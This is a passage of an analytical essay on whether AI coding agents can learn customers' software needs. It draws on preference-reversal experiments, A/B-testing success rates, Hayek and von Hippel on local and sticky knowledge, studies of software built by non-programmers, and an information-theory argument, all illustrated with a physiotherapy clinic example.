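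In the Lichtenstein and Slovic interview transcript, one student three times chose a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his answers. In principle, someone could have sold him the second bet for 550 points, swapped it for the first, which he preferred, bought that back for 400, and repeated this until he had no points left. The experimenters explained the inconsistency to 11 of the 14 students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how they could lose points this way, and two refused. One student said that his valuation of the second bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic,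 1972) reports a repeat of the experiment on a Las Vegas casino floor, where experienced gamblers playing for real money also reversed their preferences.

These results don't quite prove that people have no preference until someone asks, though they are often taken to. Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, whereas people who choose between two bets can compare the odds directly. Someone who believes in latent preferences can accept all of this and say that the students did have a true preference, which pricing measures badly. Most of the students who heard the explanation agreed to change something, which fits that view.

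It may not matter to a developer who is right. If one developer asks the clinic's owner how much a waiting list and the text messages would each be worth, and another asks the owner to choose between them, the two developers could end up with opposite priorities. They couldn't tell from the owner's answers which feature to build.

### "I'll know it when I see it"

Software engineers ran into the same difficulty in practice. In *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change* (2000), Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the University of Southern California, used IKIWISI for "I'll know it when I see it". (COTS stands for commercial off-the-shelf software.) He recalled the "good old days" when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming, and had to be complete, consistent and testable. As Brooks had argued, customers cannot supply such requirements before they have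 tried some versions, which also makes it hard to write a contract for the work in advance.

A customer who had formed a want only a second earlier would probably still use the word "know", which suggests recognizing a want that was there all along. Lists also go out of date because the customer's understanding of the problem keeps changing while the software is being developed, as the textbook section *Requirements change* describes. The clinic's owner first thought the problem was too many phone calls but, after seeing the gray boxes, thought it was too many empty rooms.

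Customers can also be wrong about a product they have explicitly asked for. Jon Noronha co-founded Gamma, whose software builds presentations from a user's text. Users said they wanted their text left exactly as it was, but when Gamma tested that against a version that made small improvements to the wording, they preferred the improvements. Noronha told Atlassian that the version that left the text unchanged had scored 100% on Gamma's own automated checks. He thinks users had meant "mostly preserve my text" from the start. If so, they already had the preference and described it loosely. They may equally have meant what they said until they saw better wording. Gamma could choose between the versions without knowing which explanation was right, and the test can't distinguish them.

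### Product discovery, step by step

Product teams have turned this into a routine. Its best-known teachers are Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who told founders in *The Four Steps to the Epiphany* to "get out of the building" and meet customers; Marty Cagan, who wrote *Inspired*; and Teresa Torres, who wrote *Continuous Discovery Habits*. They differ in vocabulary and emphasis, but the company that sells to clinics could combine their advice as follows.

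Product discovery starts with interviews, in which Torres advises asking for the story of a particular occasion instead of asking people what they want. A receptionist might answer a question about features with "something for cancellations". If she described the last late cancellation instead, she might say that she rang four patients before she found one who could come, and that the third call took ten minutes because the patient wanted to talk about his knee.

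The team then writes down what would have to be true for its idea to work. Blank treats every belief about customers as a guess until someone has checked it. Cagan distinguishes four risks: customers won't want the product, they won't be able to work out how to use it, engineers can't build it, or it won't suit the business. For the waiting list, the riskiest assumption is probably that patients will come in at two hours' notice, because if they won't, the idea fails however well the software works.

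The next step is a prototype, which should do just enough to test that assumption. It needs no software here, because someone on the team can sit in a clinic for a week with a list of waiting patients and text them by hand whenever a slot opens.

Before the trial, the team decides what result would count as success, such as patients filling 8 of the next 20 canceled slots. Otherwise the team could easily find 3 out of 20 encouraging. During the trial, the team records what patients do, which may differ from what they said they would do.

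Finally, the team revises. If patients filled only three slots but several replied that they could have come the next morning, the team might try again with cancellations made a day ahead. If hardly anyone replied, the team goes back to interviewing. In Blank's process, founders likewise return to the first step if customers won't buy. Cagan warns that at least half of a team's ideas will fail and that most of the others will need several attempts. Torres wants the people building the product to be in touch with customers at least once a week, so that the cycle continues.

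Blank insisted that founders do this themselves. An employee who hears that nobody wants the product can't change the company's plan and may not want to report it. That is a reason to give the job to somebody with authority, and it counts against a junior salesperson as much as against an AI agent.

### How often experienced teams are right

Experienced teams can't reliably tell in advance what customers will respond to, so they need trials. Large software firms have recorded how often their ideas succeed in controlled experiments, also called A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see one of two versions of a product and the firm compares the results. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published success rates in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. An idea counted as a success if the firm believed it had truly improved the "overall evaluation criterion", the measure chosen to represent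 the experiment's goal. Kohavi and his colleagues warn that the figures are rough because firms may have counted successes differently.

Newer numbers are similar. *Beyond Winning* (Bellato, Schultzberg and Ankargren, updated May 2026) reports that about 12% of experiments at Spotify win. Optimizely, which sells testing software, also reports a win rate of around 12%. The exception is *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), which collects 318 past website tests to evaluate simulated shoppers. The new version of the page won 43% of those tests.

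| Product or firm | Ideas that succeeded | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | Improvement in the firm's chosen criterion |
| Bing, Microsoft's search engine | 15% | The same |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | The same |
| Airbnb search | 8% | The same |
| Spotify | about 12% | Statistically significant gain on the main measure |
| Optimizely's data | about 12% | Win on the main measure |
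| Squoosh Bench | 43% | 95% confidence interval entirely above zero |

The 43% is hard to compare with the rest. Pasula and colleagues work for the company whose product they evaluated. They selected their tests from a larger private collection and dropped any that ran for three weeks or less. Only 21% of the remaining tests were inconclusive. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, which covers 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, estimates that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. The Squoosh collection therefore probably contains unusually decisive tests, but the old page still beat the new one in 36% of its tests.

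Some of the recorded wins are due to chance. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. With the usual statistical settings, the tests detect 80 of the good ideas, but about 22 of the 900 useless ones also appear to win. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that more than a fifth of the firm's apparent successes are then false.

A failed idea may do harm or have no noticeable effect. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of ideas at Microsoft helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. Spotify separately tracks the share of experiments from which a team learns something it can use. According to InfoQ (2025), these include tests that detect harm and tests that find no benefit despite having enough data to detect one. The share is 64% including successes, so roughly half of all Spotify's experiments give a team good evidence that its idea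 didn't help.

In *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (2024), a reply to critics of the method, Ron Kohavi points out that practically all of these ideas had already passed a round of prioritization and seemed good enough to build. Kohavi, who led experimentation at Microsoft and later worked at Airbnb, also describes Bing's most successful experiment, a longer title line for advertisements that raised revenue by 12%. The idea had been in the backlog for more than six months, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook he wrote with two colleagues.

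Experts are better at predicting how much an ordinary change will achieve. A 2023 journal article reported that rounding the corners of buttons and other elements raised clicks by 55%. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) polled 87 people who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests, and their median prediction was a gain of 0.1%. Three very large experiments then gave a combined estimate of 0.21%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The respondents had volunteered, so they may have been more skeptical than their colleagues. Still, people in this business evidently know that most changes do very little, though they have much more trouble predicting which few will do more.

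### Were the teams wrong about what people want?

A success rate measures changes in a metric, which is only a proxy for what customers want. The clinic could raise online bookings tomorrow by hiding its phone number, but patients would hate it. The revenue from Bing's longer ad titles is evidence that more people clicked on advertisements, and the textbook adds that measures of user experience did not get significantly worse, but this does not establish that anyone had wanted longer titles. Kohavi accepts that choosing the right measure is hard and that a short-term gain may not last. Some of the ideas that "failed" may therefore have given users something they valued but the firm didn't measure.

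The success rates are therefore poor evidence about what customers want, but better evidence about how well teams forecast, because the teams knew which measure they were trying to improve and usually failed.

The products in the table also leave less room for improvement than a new one would. In a quotation collected by Lenny Distilled, Kohavi links Bing's high failure rate to it being "a much more optimized domain" than Microsoft's other products. At Airbnb, 20 of 250 ideas for improving search succeeded, and together they raised bookings by 6%, or about 0.3% each. It is much harder to guess which change will bring a 0.3% gain in a product that thousands of people have already refined than to guess whether a clinic needs to prevent double bookings. The 10% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a developer's first idea for the clinic is good. Microsoft's 33% may be closer,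 though it also comes mostly from products that already had users.

A good idea can also fail because of poor execution, such as a misplaced button or a slow page. Many of the Airbnb ideas were machine-learning methods for search, as AB Tasty notes. When one of those fails, the most likely explanation is that the method didn't work well enough, not that anyone misjudged whether guests want relevant results. In a 2017 paper listed on the site of Microsoft's Experimentation Platform, Katja Kevic and colleagues examined 21,220 experiments at Bing. The experimentation process took 42 days on average, typically because a first run of a week or two had exposed a problem and the team tried again. Code from 33.4% of the experiments eventually reached all users. That is more than double Bing's 15% success rate, although code can ship without improving a measure.

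The execution objection changes what the team didn't know, but the team still needs a trial. Suppose only three patients respond to the clinic's text messages. The others may not want short-notice appointments, or they may have mistaken the message for spam. Whichever is true, the team didn't know it beforehand, and the way to find out is to reword the message and send it again.

### What has to come from a trial

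The strict form of premise 3, that some wants do not exist before the customer sees a product, is plausible but hard to establish for any particular want. Preference reversals show that the form of a question can easily change the answer, but these studies did not measure what share of software requirements customers construct on the spot. The owner's wish for a waiting list could well have been latent, and a developer who had already built software for a few clinics might even have suggested one.

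A more modest version of the claim is well supported: customers often cannot say in advance how they will respond to a product, and the professionals who build it often cannot predict this either. Some of the information a specification needs therefore has to come from showing people a version and watching what they do. This is true whether people already had the want or formed it on seeing the product. It also applies to a single clinic, which has too few patients for most A/B tests but whose staff can still use a draft for a week and report problems.

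The success rates come from human teams that still had to test their ideas despite years of experience and plenty of data. An AI agent that had read everything those teams wrote would presumably need to test its ideas too, and it could run the trial itself by sending the same text messages and counting the replies. It could also produce five drafts of the clinic's diary in the time a developer once took to produce one. The owner would still have to look at all five, and if the owner's wants are partly constructed, the order in which the agent showed the drafts might affect which one the owner asked for.

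## Why knowledge of one customer may not help with the next

A second physiotherapy clinic asks the same developer for a booking system. The developer can reuse the calendar, the reminders and the check against double booking, but not the rule about the Hales, because neither of them goes to that clinic. Premise 4 is that so much of a good specification applies to only one customer, as the Hales' rule does, that a developer has to start over with each new one.

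Knowledge from the first clinic may be too hard to pass on to the second, or it may not apply there. The Hales' divorce is easy to explain but irrelevant anywhere else. The receptionist's ability to recognize callers who need a full hour is very hard to teach, but it would probably be useful across town, where slow and apologetic callers may also need longer. People who say that customer knowledge doesn't scale tend to confuse these two problems.

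### Hayek on local facts

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic statement that local facts matter. Hayek was arguing against central planning, in which one authority directs a whole economy. He granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, but he thought an economy depends just as much on knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle. A shipper can make a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Almost everyone has some knowledge like this, and others can benefit from it only if the person who has it makes the decision or actively cooperates in making it.

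Hayek thought a planner could not simply collect these facts, because they change from day to day and statistics leave them out. Officials compile statistics by lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A company that sells one booking program to 5,000 clinics has a similar problem. It may know that patients miss 6% of appointments at the average clinic, but it can't tell from that figure why so many patients at one clinic miss theirs on Tuesday afternoons.

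The comparison is imperfect because Hayek's planner had to work from summaries, whereas a software company can keep every clinic's raw records, though it is a separate question how much a model can learn from them. Hayek also admitted that the "man on the spot" cannot decide well from local knowledge alone, because he needs to know how conditions elsewhere have changed. Prices provide this information in condensed form. A manufacturer who finds that tin has become more expensive uses less of it, without needing to know which mine has closed. But a clinic's owner cannot learn from prices which wording of a reminder has worked at thousands of other clinics, and would have to get that from someone who has dealt with them.

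### Information that is costly to move

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, treated the difficulty of obtaining local knowledge as a cost. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. The same fact can therefore be sticky for one developer and not for another.

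Information can be sticky because it is tacit, or because the person who wants it lacks the background to use it. For example, a program for mathematicians who study fractals is little help to an artist who wants to draw them. Whoever holds the information can also make it sticky by charging for it or restricting access.

Another cause, and the one that best fits the Hales, is the sheer quantity of detail. A scientist told Harry Collins how hard it is to copy another laboratory's gravitational-wave detector. Success might depend on how the original builder glued a component, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always weighs it down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. That fact is easy to pass on, but nobody knows beforehand that it matters, and passing on every detail would be impractical.

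Transferring know-how can be expensive even when both partners are willing. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study in which the economist David Teece examined 26 projects that moved technology from one country to another. Conveying and absorbing the know-how accounted for between 2% and 59% of a project's total cost, and 19% on average. These were industrial projects of the 1970s, so the percentages don't apply to software.

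Von Hippel predicted that when the information needed to solve a problem is sticky (hard to transfer) and all in one place, people will tend to solve the problem there. For example, the method of breeding hybrid corn was general, but local experiment stations and seed companies developed their own varieties because soil, rainfall, pests and the length of the growing season differed from place to place. Similarly, between 1900 and 1940 three large American contract research firms mostly took on projects that required little knowledge of the client's business. Historians who examined those projects inferred that clients kept the projects requiring more of that knowledge for their own laboratories, but they had looked only at the contractors' work.

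Von Hippel expected work to move back and forth between two places when each holds sticky information. A British supermarket chain asked a Danish bakery for a frozen cake to suit a type of social gathering that Danes don't hold. The bakery sent samples, the chain baked and tasted them and sent back comments, and the bakery adjusted the recipe. This took five versions and three months. Neither side had to teach the other what it knew about baking or British parties, because the cakes and comments were much easier to send.

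Most of this evidence comes from studies other researchers did for other purposes. In a later progress review, *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information*, von Hippel (1998) reported that early empirical work had found the expected link between the stickiness of information and where people solve problems.

The prediction is about where the work happens, and it doesn't require a human to do it. A coding agent that runs on the clinic's computer, reads its diary and can question the receptionist is working where the sticky information is. In 1994 von Hippel expected that portable computers would let designers work with users at the users' sites, and an agent is even easier to move. Stickiness therefore supports the weak conclusion, that someone or something has to be in contact with the customer, but gives little support to the strong one.

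### A model of shared and private needs

Whether one customer's facts apply to the next is a statistical question. Suppose every clinic has an ideal length for a first appointment, and write clinic *i*'s ideal length as

*μ* + *τᵢ*,

where *μ* is the average over all clinics, the shared part, and *τᵢ* is the amount by which clinic *i* differs from it, the private part. The private part averages zero and has variance *T*. If *T* is 100, clinics typically differ from the average by about 10 minutes, the square root of 100.

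A developer who has learned the exact ideal lengths at *n* clinics, and knows nothing about the next one except that it is a clinic, can do no better than guess the average of the *n*. The guess will be off because the new clinic has a private part of its own, which contributes *T* to the error variance, and because the average of *n* clinics isn't quite *μ*, which contributes *T*/*n*. The total is

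*T* + *T*/*n* = *T*(1 + 1/*n*).

However large *n* becomes, this never falls below *T*.

Now suppose the developer knows *μ* exactly and can also visit the new clinic. Timing one first appointment there gives a noisy estimate of the clinic's ideal length, since the patient may have come late or been unusually talkative. If the noise also has variance 100, the best combination of *m* such timings and the shared average has an error variance of 100/(1 + *m*).

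| What the developer knows | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One other clinic | 200 | 14.1 minutes |
| 10 other clinics | 110 | 10.5 minutes |
| 1,000 other clinics | 100.1 | 10.0 minutes |
| The shared average and one timing at this clinic | 50 | 7.1 minutes |
| The shared average and four timings at this clinic | 20 | 4.5 minutes |

Going from ten clinics to a thousand improves the typical guess by about half a minute, while a single appointment at the new clinic improves it by about three minutes. Premise 4 looks very strong in this form.

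### What other customers can still teach

The main reply is that a developer always knows more about the next customer than that it is a clinic. The developer can see its industry, size and legal duties from outside, and these predict part of what looked private. A clinic that mostly treats people after surgery will need longer first appointments than one that treats runners. If such traits account for 60% of the variance between clinics, the remaining variance is 40 instead of 100. In the model, the developer then learns as much from the traits as from one and a half timings at the new clinic. If the traits account for 90%, the developer learns as much from them as from nine timings.

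It takes data on many customers to work out which traits matter. With 20 traits and *n* clinics, a standard statistical fit has an error variance of roughly 40 × (1 + 20/*n*), provided *n* is much larger than 20. The variance is about 44 with 200 clinics and 41 with 1,000. A developer who has seen ten clinics cannot fit such a model. A software company with a thousand clinics as customers, or an AI model trained on their records, would therefore have a large advantage over a local developer, even though the local developer knows the average nearly as well.

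The remaining error matters only if the customer minds it. A clinic that can tolerate slots seven minutes too long or too short would usually be happy with a guess based on its visible traits, so nobody would need to visit, but a visit would still be needed if the owner cared about every minute. Premise 4 therefore holds for some products and customers but not others, depending on how much private variation remains and how close a fit the customer wants.

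The model also assumes that the developer knows what to ask, which was not true with the Hales. Earlier customers help with this, a benefit that the variance formula leaves out. After the trouble at the first clinic, the developer will ask the second whether any patients should never meet. That question is useful at both clinics, even though one clinic's answer is useless at the other. In Gervasi and colleagues' terms, experience with one customer turns the next customer's unknown knowns into known unknowns.

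Packaged software handles many such questions with settings. A company that had heard about pairs like the Hales from a dozen clinics could add a "keep apart" button to a patient's record. Each receptionist could then enter the names, and the company would never have to learn who the patients are.

That also avoids part of the confidentiality problem. The first clinic's developer shouldn't tell a rival clinic about the Hales or the physiotherapist's back, and may have signed a contract that forbids reusing anything learned on the job. In the model, confidentiality keeps *n* small, because each developer can draw on only a few customers. Von Hippel points out that firms often let outsiders work on part of a problem anyway, either under a legal agreement or because the part doesn't reveal the whole. A developer can usually carry a question from one clinic to another without revealing the answer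 that prompted it, but a few questions would reveal the answer. For example, if a new booking program asks which physiotherapists shouldn't lift, the owner will wonder who complained.

### How different are customers in practice?

Nikolaus Franke and von Hippel tried to measure how much users' needs vary in a survey published in 2003. They asked more than a hundred people who ran websites on Apache, a free web server program whose code anyone may change, what they needed from its security features. The needs varied widely, and many users were dissatisfied with the standard version. Those who had changed the code for themselves were more satisfied than those who had not.

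Users of other products may differ less than Apache's, who were unusually skilled and whose security needs depended heavily on what their websites had to protect. The survey also measured the total variety of needs, including predictable differences. For example, anyone who knows that one user is a bank and another a hobbyist could predict much of the difference in the security they want. Premise 4 depends on the variety that remains after such predictions, which must be smaller.

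The success of packaged software suggests that customers' needs often overlap substantially. A vendor can spread development costs over many customers, along with the cost of complying with regulations that apply to them all. But firms also buy packages that fit badly and change their habits to suit, as they did with payroll in Brooks's account. David Hsu, chief executive of Retool, which sells tools for building custom software, complained in a 2026 press release that packaged products "force you to work their way". Adventures in Nodeland's *Software Engineering Splits in Three* (2026) says that small businesses either worked around the limits of packages or used no software at all. It predicts that they will instead call a local developer, much as they call a plumber.

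Firms' needs change as they adapt to packaged software, which makes it harder to measure how much those needs differ. Two clinics that have used the same booking program for ten years will have picked up similar habits, and their needs will look more alike than they otherwise would. If custom software becomes cheap, firms will have less reason to conform, and their needs could become more varied.

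There is better evidence that firms keep work on firm-specific systems in-house. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a 2009 review of 191 articles on outsourcing, in which how specialized a system was to one firm was among the most consistent predictors of this choice. Klotz expects coding agents to favor building both the custom applications that set a firm apart from its competitors and simple utilities. Utilities aren't where customers differ most, and firms may build their own just because it has become so cheap. A rise in custom software therefore wouldn't by itself show that needs are specific to each firm.

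### When the customer builds the software

If facts about the Hales are of no use to anyone else, perhaps nobody should try to pass them on. Hayek's other option was to leave the decision to the person on the spot, and von Hippel gives an economic reason for doing so. Suppose a manufacturer serves *n* customers, and each product combines the same information from the manufacturer with different information from the customer. Making the manufacturer's information easy to use helps with all *n* products, while making one customer's information easy to use helps with only one. Other things being equal, the manufacturer should make its own knowledge easy to use and let the customers design the products.

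Makers of custom computer chips did this. Traditionally, the customer described what a chip had to do, the manufacturer's specialists designed it and made an expensive prototype, and the customer tested it, found faults and sent it back. Manufacturers then began to supply standard arrays of unconnected circuit elements, along with design software that had the factory's limits built in. Customers could design the connections, simulate the circuit and correct their mistakes in their own offices. They often changed their minds about what they wanted along the way, and could do so without telling the manufacturer.

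In *Democratizing Innovation*, von Hippel (2005) calls such a package a toolkit and says its goal is to let non-specialists design custom products that exactly meet their needs. The toolkit most office workers know is the spreadsheet. An accountant who wants to split costs differently types a formula, looks at the result and changes the formula, and the company that made the spreadsheet never learns what the costs were.

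Coding agents extend this to programs that once needed a programmer. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), a Romanian primary school teacher with no background in software development built an app for managing school trips by describing what she wanted in Romanian, although the tool made significant mistakes. She was motivated and is also an author of the study, so her single case shows only that this is possible.

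A much larger study suggests that to succeed with a coding agent, people mostly need to know their own field. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI classifiers to read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. A session was a "verified success" if the person appeared to have achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Expertise in the task made a bigger difference. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, while people with at least intermediate expertise had one in 28% to 33%. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a program must enforce counts as an expert in this study.

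A customer who uses an agent still has to tell it what to build, whereas one who writes their own formula doesn't have to explain it to anyone. Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do. The agent made the rest, and some of those would have been guesses about what the person wanted. The advantage is that the person using the agent is the one who can spot a wrong guess. If the receptionist were building the booking system, she would see the Hales side by side in the first draft and fix it within a minute.

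### What people build and whether they keep using it

People without training in programming now build a lot of software at work. Gillespie (2026), in *34% of people shipping software using AI tools*, reports on a survey of 818 American workers for Zapier, which sells software for connecting applications. About a third, or some 280 people, had never taken a college programming course or worked as a developer. Of these, 49% had shipped four or more tools in the past year, and 54% said that most or all of their tools were still in use, including 24% who said that all were.

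These figures probably make the practice look more successful than it is. Participants had to have built or deployed a working tool within the past year, which left out everyone who tried and gave up. Many of the tools were also less than a year old, and a program still in use after six months may not be after three years.

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications that AI had written almost entirely. The median time between an application's first and last changes was 8.4 days. For about 85% of applications it was no more than 90 days, and 11% were running at a working public address. These figures don't measure how many applications were abandoned, since a small tool that does its job may need no changes, and an internal tool has no public address. But *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners'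 own reports, lists two common outcomes that would produce the same pattern: prototypes good enough only for a demonstration, and projects that people drop when the code becomes too buggy or complicated.

Firms also say they are building software they would otherwise have bought. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses, in which 32% of respondents said their organization had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. In Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* (2026), 35% of teams had already replaced some functions of a purchased product, although Retool surveyed its own customers and other builders, who are not typical.

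The market as a whole has changed much less. Malo and colleagues found that purchased software's share of American software investment had risen. They also cite research that found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reports that 56.0% of 830 technology decision-makers preferred to build most of their applications in-house, compared with 56.6% half a year earlier. These findings are compatible with McKinsey's, because a firm that buys a hundred products and skips one belongs to the 32% even if its software spending rose that year. So far, customers seem to be building many small things alongside the software they buy.

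### Many users, conflicting wants and upkeep

A receptionist who builds a tool for her own desk has to satisfy only herself. If the clinic's owner builds the booking system instead, the software is still made in-house, but the owner first has to learn what the receptionist knows. In Zapier's survey, 56% of the builders without programming training made tools for customers or the general public. These builders have to find out what their users need, just as other developers do.

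Users of the same program will also want different things. One physiotherapist wants a gap after every demanding patient, another wants a full diary because he earns more that way, and the patients all want to come after work. A coding agent will build whatever the person typing asks for, so unless somebody negotiates with the others first, the program will reflect only that person's wishes, and the rest of the staff may quietly go back to the paper diary.

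Software with many users also has to control who can see what. Deng and colleagues audited 200 of the publicly running applications and found at least one security flaw in 91% of them. The most common kind, in 64% of the applications, let people see or do things they shouldn't have been able to. One application, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information. A clinic would run a similar risk if it let patients log in to a program that nobody had checked. The study did not audit comparable programs by human developers, so it doesn't show that AI-written software is less secure.

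Such flaws have little to do with private needs. Almost every program with more than one user must stop one user from reading another's private records, and experienced vendors learned this long ago from other customers. Deng and colleagues trace 63% of the flaws to a failure by the agent or the user to recognize a security requirement. So customers who build for themselves tend to know their private needs but miss some of the shared ones, which is the opposite of the problem in premise 4. Developers of coding agents can work on the shared needs once for all their customers. In the study, better instructions and a more security-conscious setup reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

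Upkeep is harder to get rid of. Klotz cites a common rule of thumb that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost comes after the initial development. The rule dates from before coding agents, which can also help with maintenance. Malo and colleagues propose comparing the full cost of buying, including setup and administration, with the full cost of building, including checking, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failures. For the clinic, over three years and with staff time at $50 an hour, the comparison might look like this:

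| Cost over three years | Buy | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $80 a month | $2,880 | |
| Setup and administration | $500 | |
| The agent's work | | $200 |
| Describing and checking the program, 20 hours | | $1,000 |
| Hosting at $15 a month | | $540 |
| Upkeep, 2 hours a month | | $3,600 |
| Total | $3,380 | $5,340 |

With these invented but plausible figures, buying is cheaper, even if the agent were free. But if the package fits poorly and the receptionist loses five minutes a day working around it, over 250 working days a year, that adds $3,125 to the cost of buying and makes building about $1,200 cheaper. A 5% chance of a $20,000 data leak then adds $1,000 to the expected cost of building, which removes most of that advantage. In this example, the price of code matters less than how badly the package fits, how much upkeep the clinic's own program needs and how likely that program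 is to fail.

In *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* (2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, draws on conversations with executives who had built impressive applications over a weekend. She says that the questions change once a business depends on such a program, and that one of them is whether anyone else will understand it in two years. If the receptionist builds the booking system and then takes a job elsewhere, her successor will be in the same position as the programmers in Naur's account who took over a compiler without help from the people who wrote it. The successor will have to find someone at the clinic who knows whether the Hales are still on bad terms.

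## What models can learn from records of how people work

The clinic's receptionist cannot explain how she picks out the callers who need a full hour, but each decision is recorded in the appointment diary. If the clinic also recorded its phone calls, it would have what she heard as well as what she decided. By contrast, she could explain the Hales' divorce in a sentence, but no file at the clinic mentions it.

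Premise 5 is that AI models learn from written data and so cannot learn facts like these. People who rely on it tend to confuse knowledge that nobody can put into words with knowledge that nobody has recorded.

| | On record | Not on record |
|---|---|---|
| People can say it | The clinic's opening hours | The Hales' divorce |
| People cannot say it | Which callers need an hour, if the clinic records its calls | The same skill, if it doesn't |

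A model can learn a skill from examples even if nobody can say what the examples have in common, as in Autor's case of recognizing chairs. But it can't learn a fact that left no trace in the records.

### The information limit

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes this exact. Let *C* be a fact about a customer, *D* the training data, *X* the context and *M* the trained model. Write I(*C*; *D*) for the information that *D* carries about *C*, meaning how much a person's uncertainty about *C* shrinks on seeing *D*. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Then

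I(*C*; *M*, *X*) ≤ I(*C*; *D*, *X*).

In words, the model and the context together cannot carry more information about the customer than the training data and the context do. The proof takes two steps. Training computes *M* from *D*, perhaps with some random numbers that have nothing to do with the customer, so *M* adds nothing for someone who already has *D* and *X*. That makes I(*C*; *D*, *M*, *X*) equal to I(*C*; *D*, *X*). Taking *D* away from that person can only reduce what they know or leave it the same, which gives the inequality. (Corrections that the developers make by hand count as part of *D*.)

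Suppose the clinic has 100 long-standing patients and exactly one pair, the Hales, who must never come within an hour of each other. Identifying them among the 4,950 possible pairs takes about 12.3 bits. Suppose also that every pair has visited on the same day 24 times, and that on each of those days any pair other than the Hales had a one-in-four chance of coming within an hour of each other. The Hales never have. The probability that another pair never has, by luck, is 0.75²⁴, or about one in a thousand, so the diary should show about five other pairs who have also stayed apart. A model with the diary in its context could therefore cut 4,950 candidates to about six, a gain of 9.7 bits.

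A weak model might miss the pattern, and a better one could use general knowledge from its training to rank the Hales first, since they share a surname and couples sometimes separate. But a couple who took turns minding their children would leave the same pattern in the diary. The receptionist could settle which explanation is right by answering one question, while more computing power or a cleverer training method could not. The answer would be a new observation, and adding it to *X* raises the right-hand side of the inequality.

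A human analyst who has read only *D* and *X* faces the same limit, so the limit supports only the narrowest reading of premise 5, that unrecorded facts are missing from the model's parameters.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the same gap in science. Researchers who work on solid electrolytes, a type of battery material, know that some published recipes keep producing unwanted by-products. They also know which candidate materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. Almost none of this is published, because journals favor positive results, so a model cannot learn it by training on more journal articles.

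### Guidance from expert tutors' replies

Where records of expert work exist, a model may be able to extract advice from them that the experts didn't give when asked. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in math tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, a study whose plan they registered in advance. They used a dataset of real online conversations in which a child in first to fifth grade makes a mistake. Each mistake is paired with the novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers who assembled the dataset had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Cho, Funk and colleagues used this framework to represent what experts can put into words.

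Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. They recruited people online who had never tutored math. Each person saw three worked examples and wrote replies to five children's mistakes. Four groups each received a different version of the guidance, and a fifth received none. After exclusions, 456 people remained. GPT-4o scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers subtracted the average score from the expert's score on the same mistake.

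| Guidance the novices received | People | Gap to experts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without the conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| Drawn from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| The framework from the expert interviews | 87 | 0.43 |
| Drawn from the conversations, with no limit on steps | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices who had the unrestricted guidance from the conversations scored about the same as the experts. They scored half a point higher than novices who had the interview framework, a statistically significant difference.

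About four-fifths of that advantage was in caring, where the two groups differed by 0.82 points. The researchers could not detect a difference in usefulness. The second of the eight steps in the model's guidance was to acknowledge the student's effort, and the last was to end with encouragement. In the interview framework, encouraging the student is only one item in a list of possible strategies.

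Cho and colleagues think this shows that the experts knew something they could not tell, but the framework's format may have mattered as much as its source. A beginner can follow "acknowledge the student's effort" more easily than a menu of strategies and intentions. When the researchers limited the model to three steps as well, its guidance did no better than the framework. If four experts had been asked to write eight tips for beginners, they might have mentioned encouragement too.

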